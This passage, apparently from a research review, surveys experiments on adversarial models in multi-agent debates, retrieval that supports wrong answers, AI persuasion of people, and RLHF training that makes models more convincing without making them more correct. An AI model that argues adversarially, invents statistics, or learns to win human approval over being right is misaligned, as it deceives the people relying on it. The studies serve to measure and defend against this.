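Larger groups were more accurate, but their members were not necessarily harder to persuade. When Amayuelas and colleagues increased the group from two members to six, accuracy still fell by about the same proportion from round to round. A single bad vote has less effect on the result in a larger group. If honest members are each right 80% of the time, a group with one adversary is right 64% of the time with three members and 82% of the time with five, even if nobody persuades anyone.

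Changing which models are in the group may be more useful than adding copies of the same model. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran five-round debates between three models on hard mathematics questions. For questions that all the honest models answered correctly at the start, they counted how often at least one of those models ended up wrong.

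| Honest members | No adversary | With an adversary | With an adversary, after replacing one honest member with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |

The adversary was another copy of the honest members' model. It did a lot of damage to the Llama group but hardly any to the GPT-4.1 group, and bringing in a different model reduced losses in both. Nilayam and colleagues credit the group's diversity, but the new model may just be better at mathematics than Llama. It also counts as one of the honest members, so the rate would fall if the new model were itself hard to mislead, even if it didn't help the others.

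Adding an outside model is also risky if nobody knows whether it is honest or adversarial. In Llama groups with no other adversary, an honest outside model raised the honest members' final accuracy from 42% to 71%, while an adversarial one lowered it to 22%.

### Warnings and the cost of stubbornness

The easiest defence is to warn the models that someone may be trying to mislead them. When Amayuelas and colleagues did this, accuracy generally rose and agreement with the adversary fell, but not for every model. They concluded that a simple warning was not enough.

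Warnings had a much larger effect in an engineering test reported in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o mini led a discussion about the pressure loss in a water pipe, while an adviser insisted on a wrong friction formula. The correct answer was 0.32 pascals, and the adviser's formula gave 0.125. The leader accepted the wrong answer every time without a warning, but rejected it in 47% of runs after a one-sentence warning. When the researchers also stopped asking for concise replies, it rejected the answer in up to 87% of runs, probably because it was then more likely to solve the problem itself first.

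The warned leader never accepted the wrong answer when an honest adviser spoke before the misleading one, but accepted it in 30% of runs when the misleading adviser spoke first. Adding more advisers had no consistent effect. On other problems, the leader easily spotted gross mistakes, such as using the formula for the wrong shape of beam, but missed subtler ones more often.

The stronger leaders, GPT-4o and o3-mini, never accepted the misleading adviser's answer to the pipe problem, but GPT-4o was still right only 62% of the time. When all the advisers were honest, warnings made discussions longer and left more of them without a decision, because the leader kept looking for a misleading adviser.

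Many of these tests reward a model for refusing to change its answer. Zhao and colleagues found that listeners resisted persuasion better when told to check an argument's logic and evidence, but every argument in that MMLU test supported a wrong answer. A model that ignored all advice would have scored perfectly, though in normal use it would miss useful corrections. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models that debated honestly changed wrong answers to right ones far more often than the reverse.

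A fairer test includes both good and bad advice. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), three turns of misleading arguments lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 55.9% to 27.3%, while three turns of arguments for the right answer raised it to 93.5%. GPT-4o gave up 51% of its correct answers under misleading pressure and corrected 85% of its wrong ones after good arguments. It was too easy to mislead, but good arguments changed its answers more often than misleading ones did. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) describes training on both kinds of exchange, so that a model learns to resist misinformation without rejecting valid corrections.

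Ju and colleagues trained the honest members to prefer the answers they would have given with no adversary present. This raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 25.4% to 68.8%. With no adversary, the members scored 71.3%, slightly better than before the training, which suggests that it hadn't made them stubborn. But the researchers didn't retrain the adversary, so it had no chance to adapt to the new defence.

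## What retrieved documents add to a wrong answer, and how retrieval quality matters

Amayuelas and colleagues gave a misleading model web pages to argue from, but they didn't vary what the pages contained. Other researchers have tested models with retrieved documents that were irrelevant, insufficient, outdated, one-sided or false. Most measured whether the answers were right, and very few measured whether a judge believed the wrong ones.

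### How accurate quotations can support a false answer

Suppose a gardener asks whether glyphosate will clear the dandelions from a lawn without harming the grass. In this invented example, the system answers "yes" and quotes a sentence from each of three web pages, with links:

- "Glyphosate kills dandelions, including their roots."
- "Farmers spray glyphosate over growing maize, a member of the grass family, without killing the crop."
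- "In soil, glyphosate has a typical half-life of about 47 days."

All three sentences are accurate, but the answer is wrong, and following it will kill the lawn. Farmers can spray the maize because seed companies have engineered it to tolerate glyphosate, but ordinary lawn grass doesn't tolerate it. This explanation may well have been in the next sentence of the page about maize, which the system left out.

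The documents make the false answer look sound. They supply specific details, such as the maize and the 47 days, that a model answering from memory might not have produced. The 47-day half-life is true but irrelevant, because the spray kills grass through its leaves. The sentence about maize is quoted selectively. If one of the pages is from a university, the answer also seems to have the university's backing, although nobody there has recommended glyphosate for lawns. Without documents, the model might have admitted that it didn't know.

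Checking each sentence against its citation would not catch this error, because each quoted sentence matches its source. The mistake is in the step from maize to lawn grass, which has no citation.

Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, found real answers of this kind in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results. In response to a search about whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer, one answer stated, with a citation, that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer returning. According to the cited page, the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with particular mutations. Another answer reported a "significant increase" in undiagnosed diabetes. The increase was statistically significant,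 but only from 10.3% to 11.6%.

### Irrelevant documents

A common automatic check can miss retrieved documents on the wrong subject, even though they should be the easiest kind of bad retrieval to notice. Dhole and colleagues replaced some of the documents their system had retrieved for controversial topics with random documents from other topics. They counted a document as relevant if ProCon.org, a debate website, had cited it on that topic. A model then rated relevance both by giving the whole set a single score and by judging each document separately.

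| Documents replaced | Relevant documents | Single score (0 to 1) | Share judged relevant one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 0.92 | 55% |
| 20% | 25% | 0.82 | 35% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.91 | 17% |
| 70% | 4% | 0.82 | 6% |

When half of the documents had been replaced, the single score was almost the same as at the start, but the document-by-document check reflected the drop in relevant documents. Replacing half at random would normally leave about 25% relevant, and it isn't clear why the share fell to 10%. The experiment tested the check, not the answers, so it didn't measure how much harm the irrelevant documents would have done.

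Retrieved documents can mislead a model when they look relevant but aren't. *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a band. The search returned a page about a film with the same name, which led the model to a wrong answer.

### Insufficient documents

A document can be about the right subject and still not contain the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call documents sufficient if they contain all the information needed for a definite answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with a question asking which laboratory's Room 404 gave its name to the "404" error shown when a web page is missing. A passage explaining what the error means is relevant, but a sufficient one would have to place Room 404 at CERN, the European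 physics laboratory.

The Room 404 story is generally considered a myth, so this example also shows that documents can meet the definition of sufficient and still contain a wrong answer. Joren and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a system has to assess the documents without knowing the right answer.

Models tested with retrieved documents were more accurate overall than without them, but they also declined to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%.

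Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without documents and to 66.1% when its documents were insufficient. The second figure covers only questions where retrieval fell short, which may be harder than average, so the documents may not account for the whole increase.

Joren and colleagues also tested models on 115 questions for which people had judged whether the documents were sufficient.

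| Model | Wrong, sufficient documents | Wrong, insufficient documents | Declined, insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Only 52 of the questions had insufficient documents, so each answer changes the results for that group by about two percentage points. Even so, the difference for Claude is large. It was rarely wrong when it had the information it needed, but it often guessed when it didn't.

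A model that admits ignorance less often can cause more false beliefs even if its answers become more reliable. Suppose that without documents a model gets 20 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 60. With documents, it gets 50 right and 35 wrong, and declines 15. The share of its answers that are right rises from 50% to 59%. But a judge who accepts 80% of all answers, right or wrong, now accepts 28 wrong ones instead of 16. The judge's false-positive rate is still 80%, so the increase comes from the model giving more wrong answers, not more convincing ones.

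Retrieval doesn't always have this effect. On MuSiQue, a test whose questions require combining several facts, the share of questions that the small model Mistral declined to answer fell from 29.8% without documents to 11.8% with them. Its share of wrong answers also fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%, because it got many more questions right.

### Outdated documents

An outdated document may contain convincing details and an answer that was correct when it was written. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared successive monthly versions of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed. They turned each change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one, then tested three models on 10,000 of these questions.

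An answer scored 1 if it was right, 0 if the model was unsure, and −1 if it was wrong or misleading. A model that was right on 60% of questions, unsure on 20% and wrong on 20% would score 40%. The best of the three, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 51.7%, and the weakest, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 29.9%.

The models did fairly well when the search returned current documents and no outdated ones. Adding outdated documents alongside the current ones reduced performance by at least 20%, even though the models had enough information to tell them apart. Each document carried the date of its last change, and the instructions gave today's date and told the model to prefer recent information.

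When the search returned outdated documents but no current ones, the models often gave confident wrong answers. When it returned neither, they tended to say they were unsure. So for a question about a fact that has changed, an outdated page can be worse than no page.

### One-sided documents

Retrieval can also favour one answer because the question's wording favours it. Wong and colleagues ran 178 medical searches on Google and on Perplexity, an AI search engine, including some about 13 diagnoses that doctors dispute. Every answer mentioned the dispute when they searched for just the condition's name. When they searched for its symptoms, which assumes that the condition exists, only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did.

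They also asked Google and Perplexity why each of 28 medical procedures was safe, and why it was dangerous. On average, 16% of the pages cited in either of Google's two answers appeared in both, compared with 31% for Perplexity. Any two differently worded searches would probably return somewhat different pages, so the slant of the questions may not fully explain why the cited pages differed.

The answers about complications are clearer evidence of omission. Only 4% of Google's and 5% of Perplexity's gave any figures on how often complications occur, and only 6% and 10%, respectively, mentioned the procedure's benefits. Arguably, a patient who asks for complications should get a list of them, and may already know the benefits. Wong and colleagues reply that people looking for health information tend to favour whatever confirms their existing views, and that a literal answer encourages this.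 They didn't test what patients believed after reading the answers.

Dhole and colleagues measured how much instructions can bias retrieval toward one side of a topic. In an ordinary keyword search, 19% of the top ten results were documents that ProCon.org had cited for the "pro" side. Having a model reorder the results by relevance raised this to 25%, and telling it to favour the "pro" side raised it to 33%. The equivalent instruction for the "con" side made no difference.

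Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, studied slanted material that people had written for their own purposes. They collected 16,331 documents from Reddit and 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. The misleading posts mostly relied on framing and omission, and rarely contained outright falsehoods. Without any posts, the models' accuracy at judging the claims ranged from 57% for OLMo 1B to 75% for Claude 3.5. Every system did worse when retrieval could return misleading posts. People who judged claims with the same kind of material did better than the models.

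Two features of the test may exaggerate the harm. PolitiFact publishes its verdicts online, so the models may have learned some of them in training, which would help them most when they answered from memory. Zeng and colleagues also labelled a post as misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, so tests that used only those posts were likely to produce errors in similar models. Retrieval from the full collection is a fairer test, since 11% of its documents were misleading, 16% were helpful, and the rest were unrelated to the verdict.

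### False documents

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*) tested documents with false answers by replacing the correct answer in web pages with a plausible wrong one. One question was when Michael Jordan was born. Some documents give 1963 for the basketball player, others give 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a false one gives 1998. A model's response counted as correct only if it included every right answer that the documents supported and no false one.

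One test used 200 questions, each with two right answers and one document for each answer. As the researchers increased the number of false documents to three, accuracy fell by 46%, both when the model read all the documents together and with a method designed to filter out unreliable ones.

Repetition can distort an answer even if every document is accurate. Earlier tests of conflicting evidence, including one by Wan and colleagues in 2024, supported each answer equally. Wang and colleagues instead used questions with two right answers, supporting one with a single document and the other with up to three. Accuracy fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, because the model tended to leave out the answer with less support. A false claim copied by many websites could gain an advantage in the same way.

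### When retrieval reduces errors

Despite these failures, models usually answer more accurately with documents than without. Hu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six collections, with documents retrieved from Wikipedia. Plain retrieval raised accuracy on five of them. On two collections of factual questions, accuracy rose from 17.4% to 38.2% (Natural Questions) and from 19.2% to 37.6% (PopQA). The exception was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require reasoning, where accuracy was about 63% either way.

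Retrieval reduces the number of wrong answers, which limits the harm done if the remaining ones are more convincing. On Natural Questions, it reduced the answers marked wrong from about 83 to 62 per 100 questions. A judge would have to become about a third more likely to accept each wrong answer before it accepted more wrong answers overall. That calculation counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it overstates the benefit of retrieval if the model often declined to answer without documents.

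Documents help most when a question depends on information the model is unlikely to recall in full. On Wang and colleagues' questions with several right answers, Llama 3.3 70B gave a complete and correct answer 4.3% of the time from memory and 54.2% of the time with documents.

### Better facts and more persuasive arguments

These results don't show whether documents make a wrong answer more believable, because Joren, Ouyang, Zeng, Wang, Hu and their colleagues measured the accuracy of models' answers, and Wong and colleagues measured what the answers contained. Research on systems that write arguments is more relevant because it also includes ratings of how convincing the arguments are.

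In *R-Debater*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes speeches for formal debates. It searches a collection of 1,000 earlier debates, looks for flaws in the opponent's reasoning, and chooses passages that use argument techniques well. It then drafts a speech and revises it until a model approves. Li and colleagues compared this system on 32 new debates with the same models using no documents, and with plain retrieval. They used InspireScore to rate persuasiveness (including emotional appeal and clarity), logic and factual accuracy separately.

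| Model | Persuasiveness: no documents | Plain retrieval | R-Debater | Facts: no documents | Plain retrieval | R-Debater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.757 | 0.761 | 0.842 | 0.226 | 0.609 | 0.627 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.783 | 0.732 | 0.866 | 0.158 | 0.582 | 0.594 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.780 | 0.772 | 0.789 | 0.190 | 0.567 | 0.701 |

Persuasiveness depended more on how the system used evidence than on whether it had any. Plain retrieval greatly improved the factual scores but barely changed persuasiveness, lowering it for two of the models. The full system raised both. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, Li and colleagues removed the part of the system that identifies and applies argument techniques. Persuasiveness fell from 0.841 to 0.371, and the factual score from 0.700 to 0.531.

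People's preferences fit this pattern. Twenty members of a university debating society chose between speeches by four systems. They picked R-Debater 76.32% of the time, a rival multi-agent system 15.79%, and the model without documents 7.89%. They never picked plain retrieval. These percentages match 29, 6 and 3 choices, so there may have been only 38 choices in total.

R-Debater's evaluation scores persuasiveness separately from the accuracy of individual facts, but its overall score averages these two scores with one for logic, so high persuasiveness can offset poor accuracy. It doesn't measure whether the conclusion is true, because debate motions generally have no agreed answer. The system retrieves passages from earlier debaters' speeches and selects them partly by how well the speaker argued, which doesn't guarantee that the speaker's facts were right.

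Dhole and colleagues' evaluation doesn't check whether arguments are true. To test its model judges, the researchers took arguments by human experts, averaging 32 sentences, and replaced some sentences with statements that contradicted the sources. Scores for quality and for agreement with the sources fell as the number of false sentences rose from none to five to 20. The scores were unreliable for smaller differences in the number of false sentences, so a long argument with a few of them could still receive a high rating for quality.

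### Filtering, debating and abstaining

One remedy is to filter out unreliable documents before the model answers. Wang and colleagues tested Astute RAG, a method in which the model first writes down relevant information from its training. It then groups this text and the retrieved documents by whether they agree, and answers from the group that seems most reliable.

They compared it with their own method, a debate over the documents. Each document goes to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy combines the answers and explains its reasoning. The first copies can then revise their answers, for up to three rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

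| Model | Conflicting documents: read together | Filtered | Debated | Several right answers: read together | Filtered | Debated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 | 37.1 | 43.1 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.5 | 44.6 | 57.7 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 | 51.5 | 15.0 | 63.0 |

Filtering helped when one answer was right and some documents contradicted it. It hurt when several answers were right, presumably because it discarded some of them along with the documents that disagreed. In that case, GPT-4o mini lost 36.5 points.

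Debate did better on both tests, but much of the benefit came before any debating took place. Of the 15.8 points Llama gained on the conflicting documents, 5.3 came from the extra rounds of debate. The rest came from reading the documents separately and combining the results. On a harder test that mixed false documents, irrelevant documents and questions with several right answers, debate raised Llama's accuracy only from 32.6% to 34.4%.

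Hu and colleagues have models debate twice, first about what to search for and then about the answer. In the first debate, one model defends the current search results, another proposes new searches, and a third decides. In the second, one debater starts from the retrieved documents and the other from memory, so a false page can't mislead both at the start.

Adding debate to retrieval raised accuracy from 14.8% to 28.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 25.8% to 30.8% on HotpotQA, both of which require combining facts from several pages. Accuracy changed by less than two points on three collections of simpler questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy still reached 26.0% without the debate about searches, so most of the gain came from debating the answer. Debate therefore seems worthwhile mainly for questions that need several steps.

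A system can also decline to answer. Joren and colleagues found that models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions even when the documents were insufficient, so declining all of those questions would lose many correct answers. They instead predicted errors by combining a model's rating of whether the documents were sufficient with the answering model's confidence in its own answer. The system declines when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold the developer sets.

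Using a rating of the documents along with confidence to decide which questions to answer raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%, compared with using confidence alone. For Gemma on MuSiQue, adding the document rating made no difference. Training a model to decline was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know". It then declined only 1% to 2% of questions on MuSiQue, down from 11.8% before the training, and about three quarters of its answers were wrong.

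Declining to answer protects people from wrong answers but doesn't give them the information they need. The system can keep searching instead. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of a question about the specifications of a server used in a project. The first search finds only the server's ID number, so the system uses that number to search a second database.

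Further searching can also make judges less likely to settle on a wrong answer. In *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification*, Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026) had models argue for and against claims about COVID-19 before three model judges. The debaters could search for new medical abstracts in each round. The judges' majority verdict was right 81.7% of the time, 10 percentage points more than with an ordinary debate between models.

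When the researchers removed the new searches, accuracy fell by 7.5 points, but agreement among the judges rose from 0.468 to 0.599, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Few other retrieval experiments have measured judges' verdicts as well as accuracy. The full system's accuracy varied from 79% to 95% across three runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the pattern holds, agreement among judges who have all read the same few documents is weak evidence that they are right.

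## Experiments on changing people's minds

Most of the experiments so far used models as judges, but an argument that persuades a model won't necessarily persuade a person. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) cites earlier research in which the passages a model predicted would be persuasive often weren't the ones that persuaded people. A selector meant to change people's minds therefore needs to learn from people's reactions.

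Hackenburg and colleagues trained such a selector. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, they recruited 76,977 adults in the UK, most of whom chatted with a model that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers checked 466,769 factual claims the models made.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues list "reward modelling" among their training methods, but it is a form of best-of-N sampling. At each turn, a version of GPT-4o chose among 12 drafts, or 20 in the last experiment, and the persuading model's weights stayed the same.

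Selection increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points with two open Llama models. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, had its average effect rise from about 6 points to about 9, which made it roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

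Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited computing power could use selection to build a highly persuasive system. But they would still need a good selector. The one that improved the small Llama model was a version of GPT-4o, and training it required tens of thousands of conversations with real people.

Selection helped the leading commercial models much less. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, for a combined gain of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, which gives the selector less to choose from. A simple formula shows why that would matter. If the selector's scores and the drafts' true effects both follow bell curves,

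expected gain from one choice = m × ρ × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, and ρ is the correlation between those effects and the selector's scores. The number m is how many standard deviations the best score typically lies above the average, which is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. If ρ is 0.5, choosing among 12 drafts gains about 1.6 points when σ is 2 points, but only 0.4 points when σ is 0.5. Going from 12 drafts to 20 increases the gain by only 15%, so extra drafts can't make up for a lack of variety. The low gain could also mean that the selector ranked the commercial models' drafts less accurately, which would lower ρ.

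The selector chose only among replies that used the same persuasion strategy, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing across strategies would work better. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points on average across all the methods they tried, which included giving the selector personal details about the listener.

Selection also reduced the share of the Llama models' claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points, and the models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. Suppose a model makes 6 claims per conversation and 80% are accurate, so that 1.2 are inaccurate. After the same changes, it would make 7.15 claims with 77.8% accurate, leaving about 1.6 inaccurate ones, a third more than before. The number of accurate claims would also rise, from 4.8 to about 5.6.

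These accuracy figures depend on an automated check. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted anything above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

This is the most direct evidence about how best-of-N affects people, but the selector picked answers for their persuasiveness. Selecting for correctness or helpfulness might make errors more convincing by a smaller amount, or not at all, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

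### Persuading people with more claims

Much of the variation in persuasiveness in these experiments was associated with the number of checkable claims a model made in a conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues call information density. "Unemployment fell last year" is a checkable claim, but "we owe it to our children" isn't.

The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing both did worse than the simple instruction. Strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by an average of 0.30 points per additional claim. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasiveness was 0.76, although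 the data were compatible with anything from 0.05 to 0.99.

At that rate, extra claims explain little of the gain from selection. The Llama models' 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points they gained. The selector may have favoured claims that suited the listener better, or features of a reply unrelated to its claims. The rate comes from comparing strategies, so it could also be different for selection.

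A later comparison with human experts tested more directly whether quantity matters. Evidence on earlier models had been mixed. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people, although the results varied widely between studies.

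In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had a clear advantage over the human persuaders, who included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The human persuaders chose the issues and researched them for about eight hours, and the best persuaders won prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points) |
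|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and responded almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

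This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from producing more text more quickly. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims mattered in particular, because the limits changed length, speed and number of claims together. The coached debaters also matched the restricted AI with far fewer claims. Coaching had added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% rise, which implies that they made fewer than five per conversation. Still, across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Averages hide most of the differences between individual listeners, so the number of claims would predict one person's reaction much less well.

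The researchers don't report using best-of-N for the AI persuaders, and they mention web search only for fact-checking. A model can therefore beat expert persuaders without either technique. Best-of-N probably wouldn't add much, since it helped the commercial models so little in 2025. Retrieval could supply more facts, but these may be unnecessary for a model that already makes 37 claims in a conversation.

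Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A single conversation may therefore matter little in the long run, unless people act on their new opinion soon afterwards or have many such conversations. A separate study measured an immediate action by inviting people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

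### False claims work about as well as true ones

Participants in the expert comparison seem hardly to have noticed false claims, so a selector trained on their reactions might not learn to avoid such claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with people's impression that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

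That doesn't mean falsehoods are more persuasive than facts. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

They also looked for an extra effect of falsehood across all the versions of the experiment. In simplified form, they fitted

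average opinion change = a + b × all claims + c × inaccurate claims

If falsehoods had a special power to persuade, c would be positive, but it was not significantly positive in any of the three experiments.

Even if c is zero, so that replacing a true claim with a false one changes nothing, adding a false claim still moves opinion by b, as much as adding a true one. The expert comparison also found accurate and inaccurate claims about equally linked to persuasion. People's reactions therefore give a selector trained on them no basis for favoring the accurate draft.

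More persuasive systems may be less accurate because models run short of reliable facts when they try to make many claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to provide information, and 62% were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. In the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive, the models made 22.1 claims on average, and 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

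However, training the Llama models on persuasive conversations raised their share of accurate claims by 4.89 points without making them less persuasive. If true and false claims are equally persuasive, a developer could also use retrieval to replace false claims with true ones and lose little persuasive power. The developer would have to value accuracy for its own sake, because it wouldn't make the answers more persuasive.

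Timm and colleagues ran a much smaller test of fabricated evidence, in which 33 people had written debates with GPT-4o mini on topics such as space tourism and drug imports. Each person took part in four debates and read two prepared arguments. In one kind of debate, the model could invent realistic statistics and sources. In another, it received the person's demographic details and personality test results. A "mixed" version used three copies of the model, which discussed each reply in private. One suggested how to appeal to the person, one supplied statistics, invented if necessary, and one wrote the reply.

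| What the person saw | Share who moved towards the model's or writer's side |
|---|---|
| Debate, no special strategy | 42.7% |
| Debate with statistics, invented if necessary | 43.5% |
| Debate with personal details | 34.0% |
| Debate with both, through three copies | 51.0% |
| Argument written by a person | 32.1% |
| Argument written by the model | 45.9% |

Allowing the model to invent statistics made almost no difference by itself, which agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' result. Timm and colleagues suggest that the statistics often didn't address the participant's argument. In one debate, a participant wanted companies to report their effect on the climate, and the model answered with figures on what the reporting would cost those companies.

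Each figure has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, and with 33 people, the difference between 51% and 42.7% is about three people. The figures therefore don't establish that the mixed version is more persuasive. That version also combined invented statistics, personal details and a private planning stage, so there is no way to tell which of them helped. Timm and colleagues included no debate in which the model had to use genuine statistics, so it is also unclear whether inventing them had any effect.

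### Being talked into a wrong answer

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. With a quiz, researchers can measure how often people accept a definitely wrong answer, which they can't do with political opinions. Each quiz taker answered ten questions with two possible answers, covering general knowledge, illusions and forecasts. About one in five worked alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader, who was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer, as in consultancy. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for changing minds.

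| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Another participant | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude helped more than human persuaders did when it argued for the correct answer, which quiz takers then chose 88.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% for human persuaders. It also did more harm when it argued for a wrong answer, which they chose 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4%. The gap may have been much smaller for correct answers partly because there was less room for improvement.

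We can estimate from these figures how often a persuader like Claude must be right to do more good than harm. If it argues for the right answer with probability p, quiz takers would get 82.4p + 55.1(1 − p) per cent of questions right. When p is about 55%, that equals the 70.2% they get right alone. A persuader that was right 90% of the time would raise their score to nearly 80%, although on the questions it got wrong they would do worse than alone. The estimate assumes that the persuader is equally likely to be wrong on easy and hard questions, which is unlikely when a model chooses its own answers.

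In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was better than human persuaders at arguing for wrong answers, but not for correct ones. When it argued for wrong answers, quiz takers' accuracy fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. The human figures came from the first experiment, so this comparison is less reliable than the one for Claude. Liu and colleagues don't report selecting among drafts or retrieving documents for either model, so their results are a baseline for what those techniques might add.

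People became harder to mislead with practice. The share who chose Claude's answer when it was wrong fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed its correct advice didn't fall reliably. After some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they followed its advice on 60.5% of questions, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. But these quiz takers noticed the bad advice because they knew the right answer, and people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. Claude was also wrong half the time, so quiz takers had many chances to catch it.

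Liu and colleagues wondered whether Claude's confident wording explained its success. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than human persuaders, and persuaders who used more of them won more agreement. The expert comparison doesn't support this as a general explanation, because AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders in that comparison, and adjusting for this wording didn't reduce AI's advantage.

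### Training a model to sound right

Liu and colleagues told their models to argue for wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make wrong answers more convincing without that instruction. Like best-of-N, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a model to score answers, but it also changes the answering model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more common.

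Researchers trained small models on programming problems and on questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Khan and colleagues used for their debates. People judged answers the models gave before and after training. They had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. Training hardly changed how often the models were correct, but people approved their answers more often afterward.

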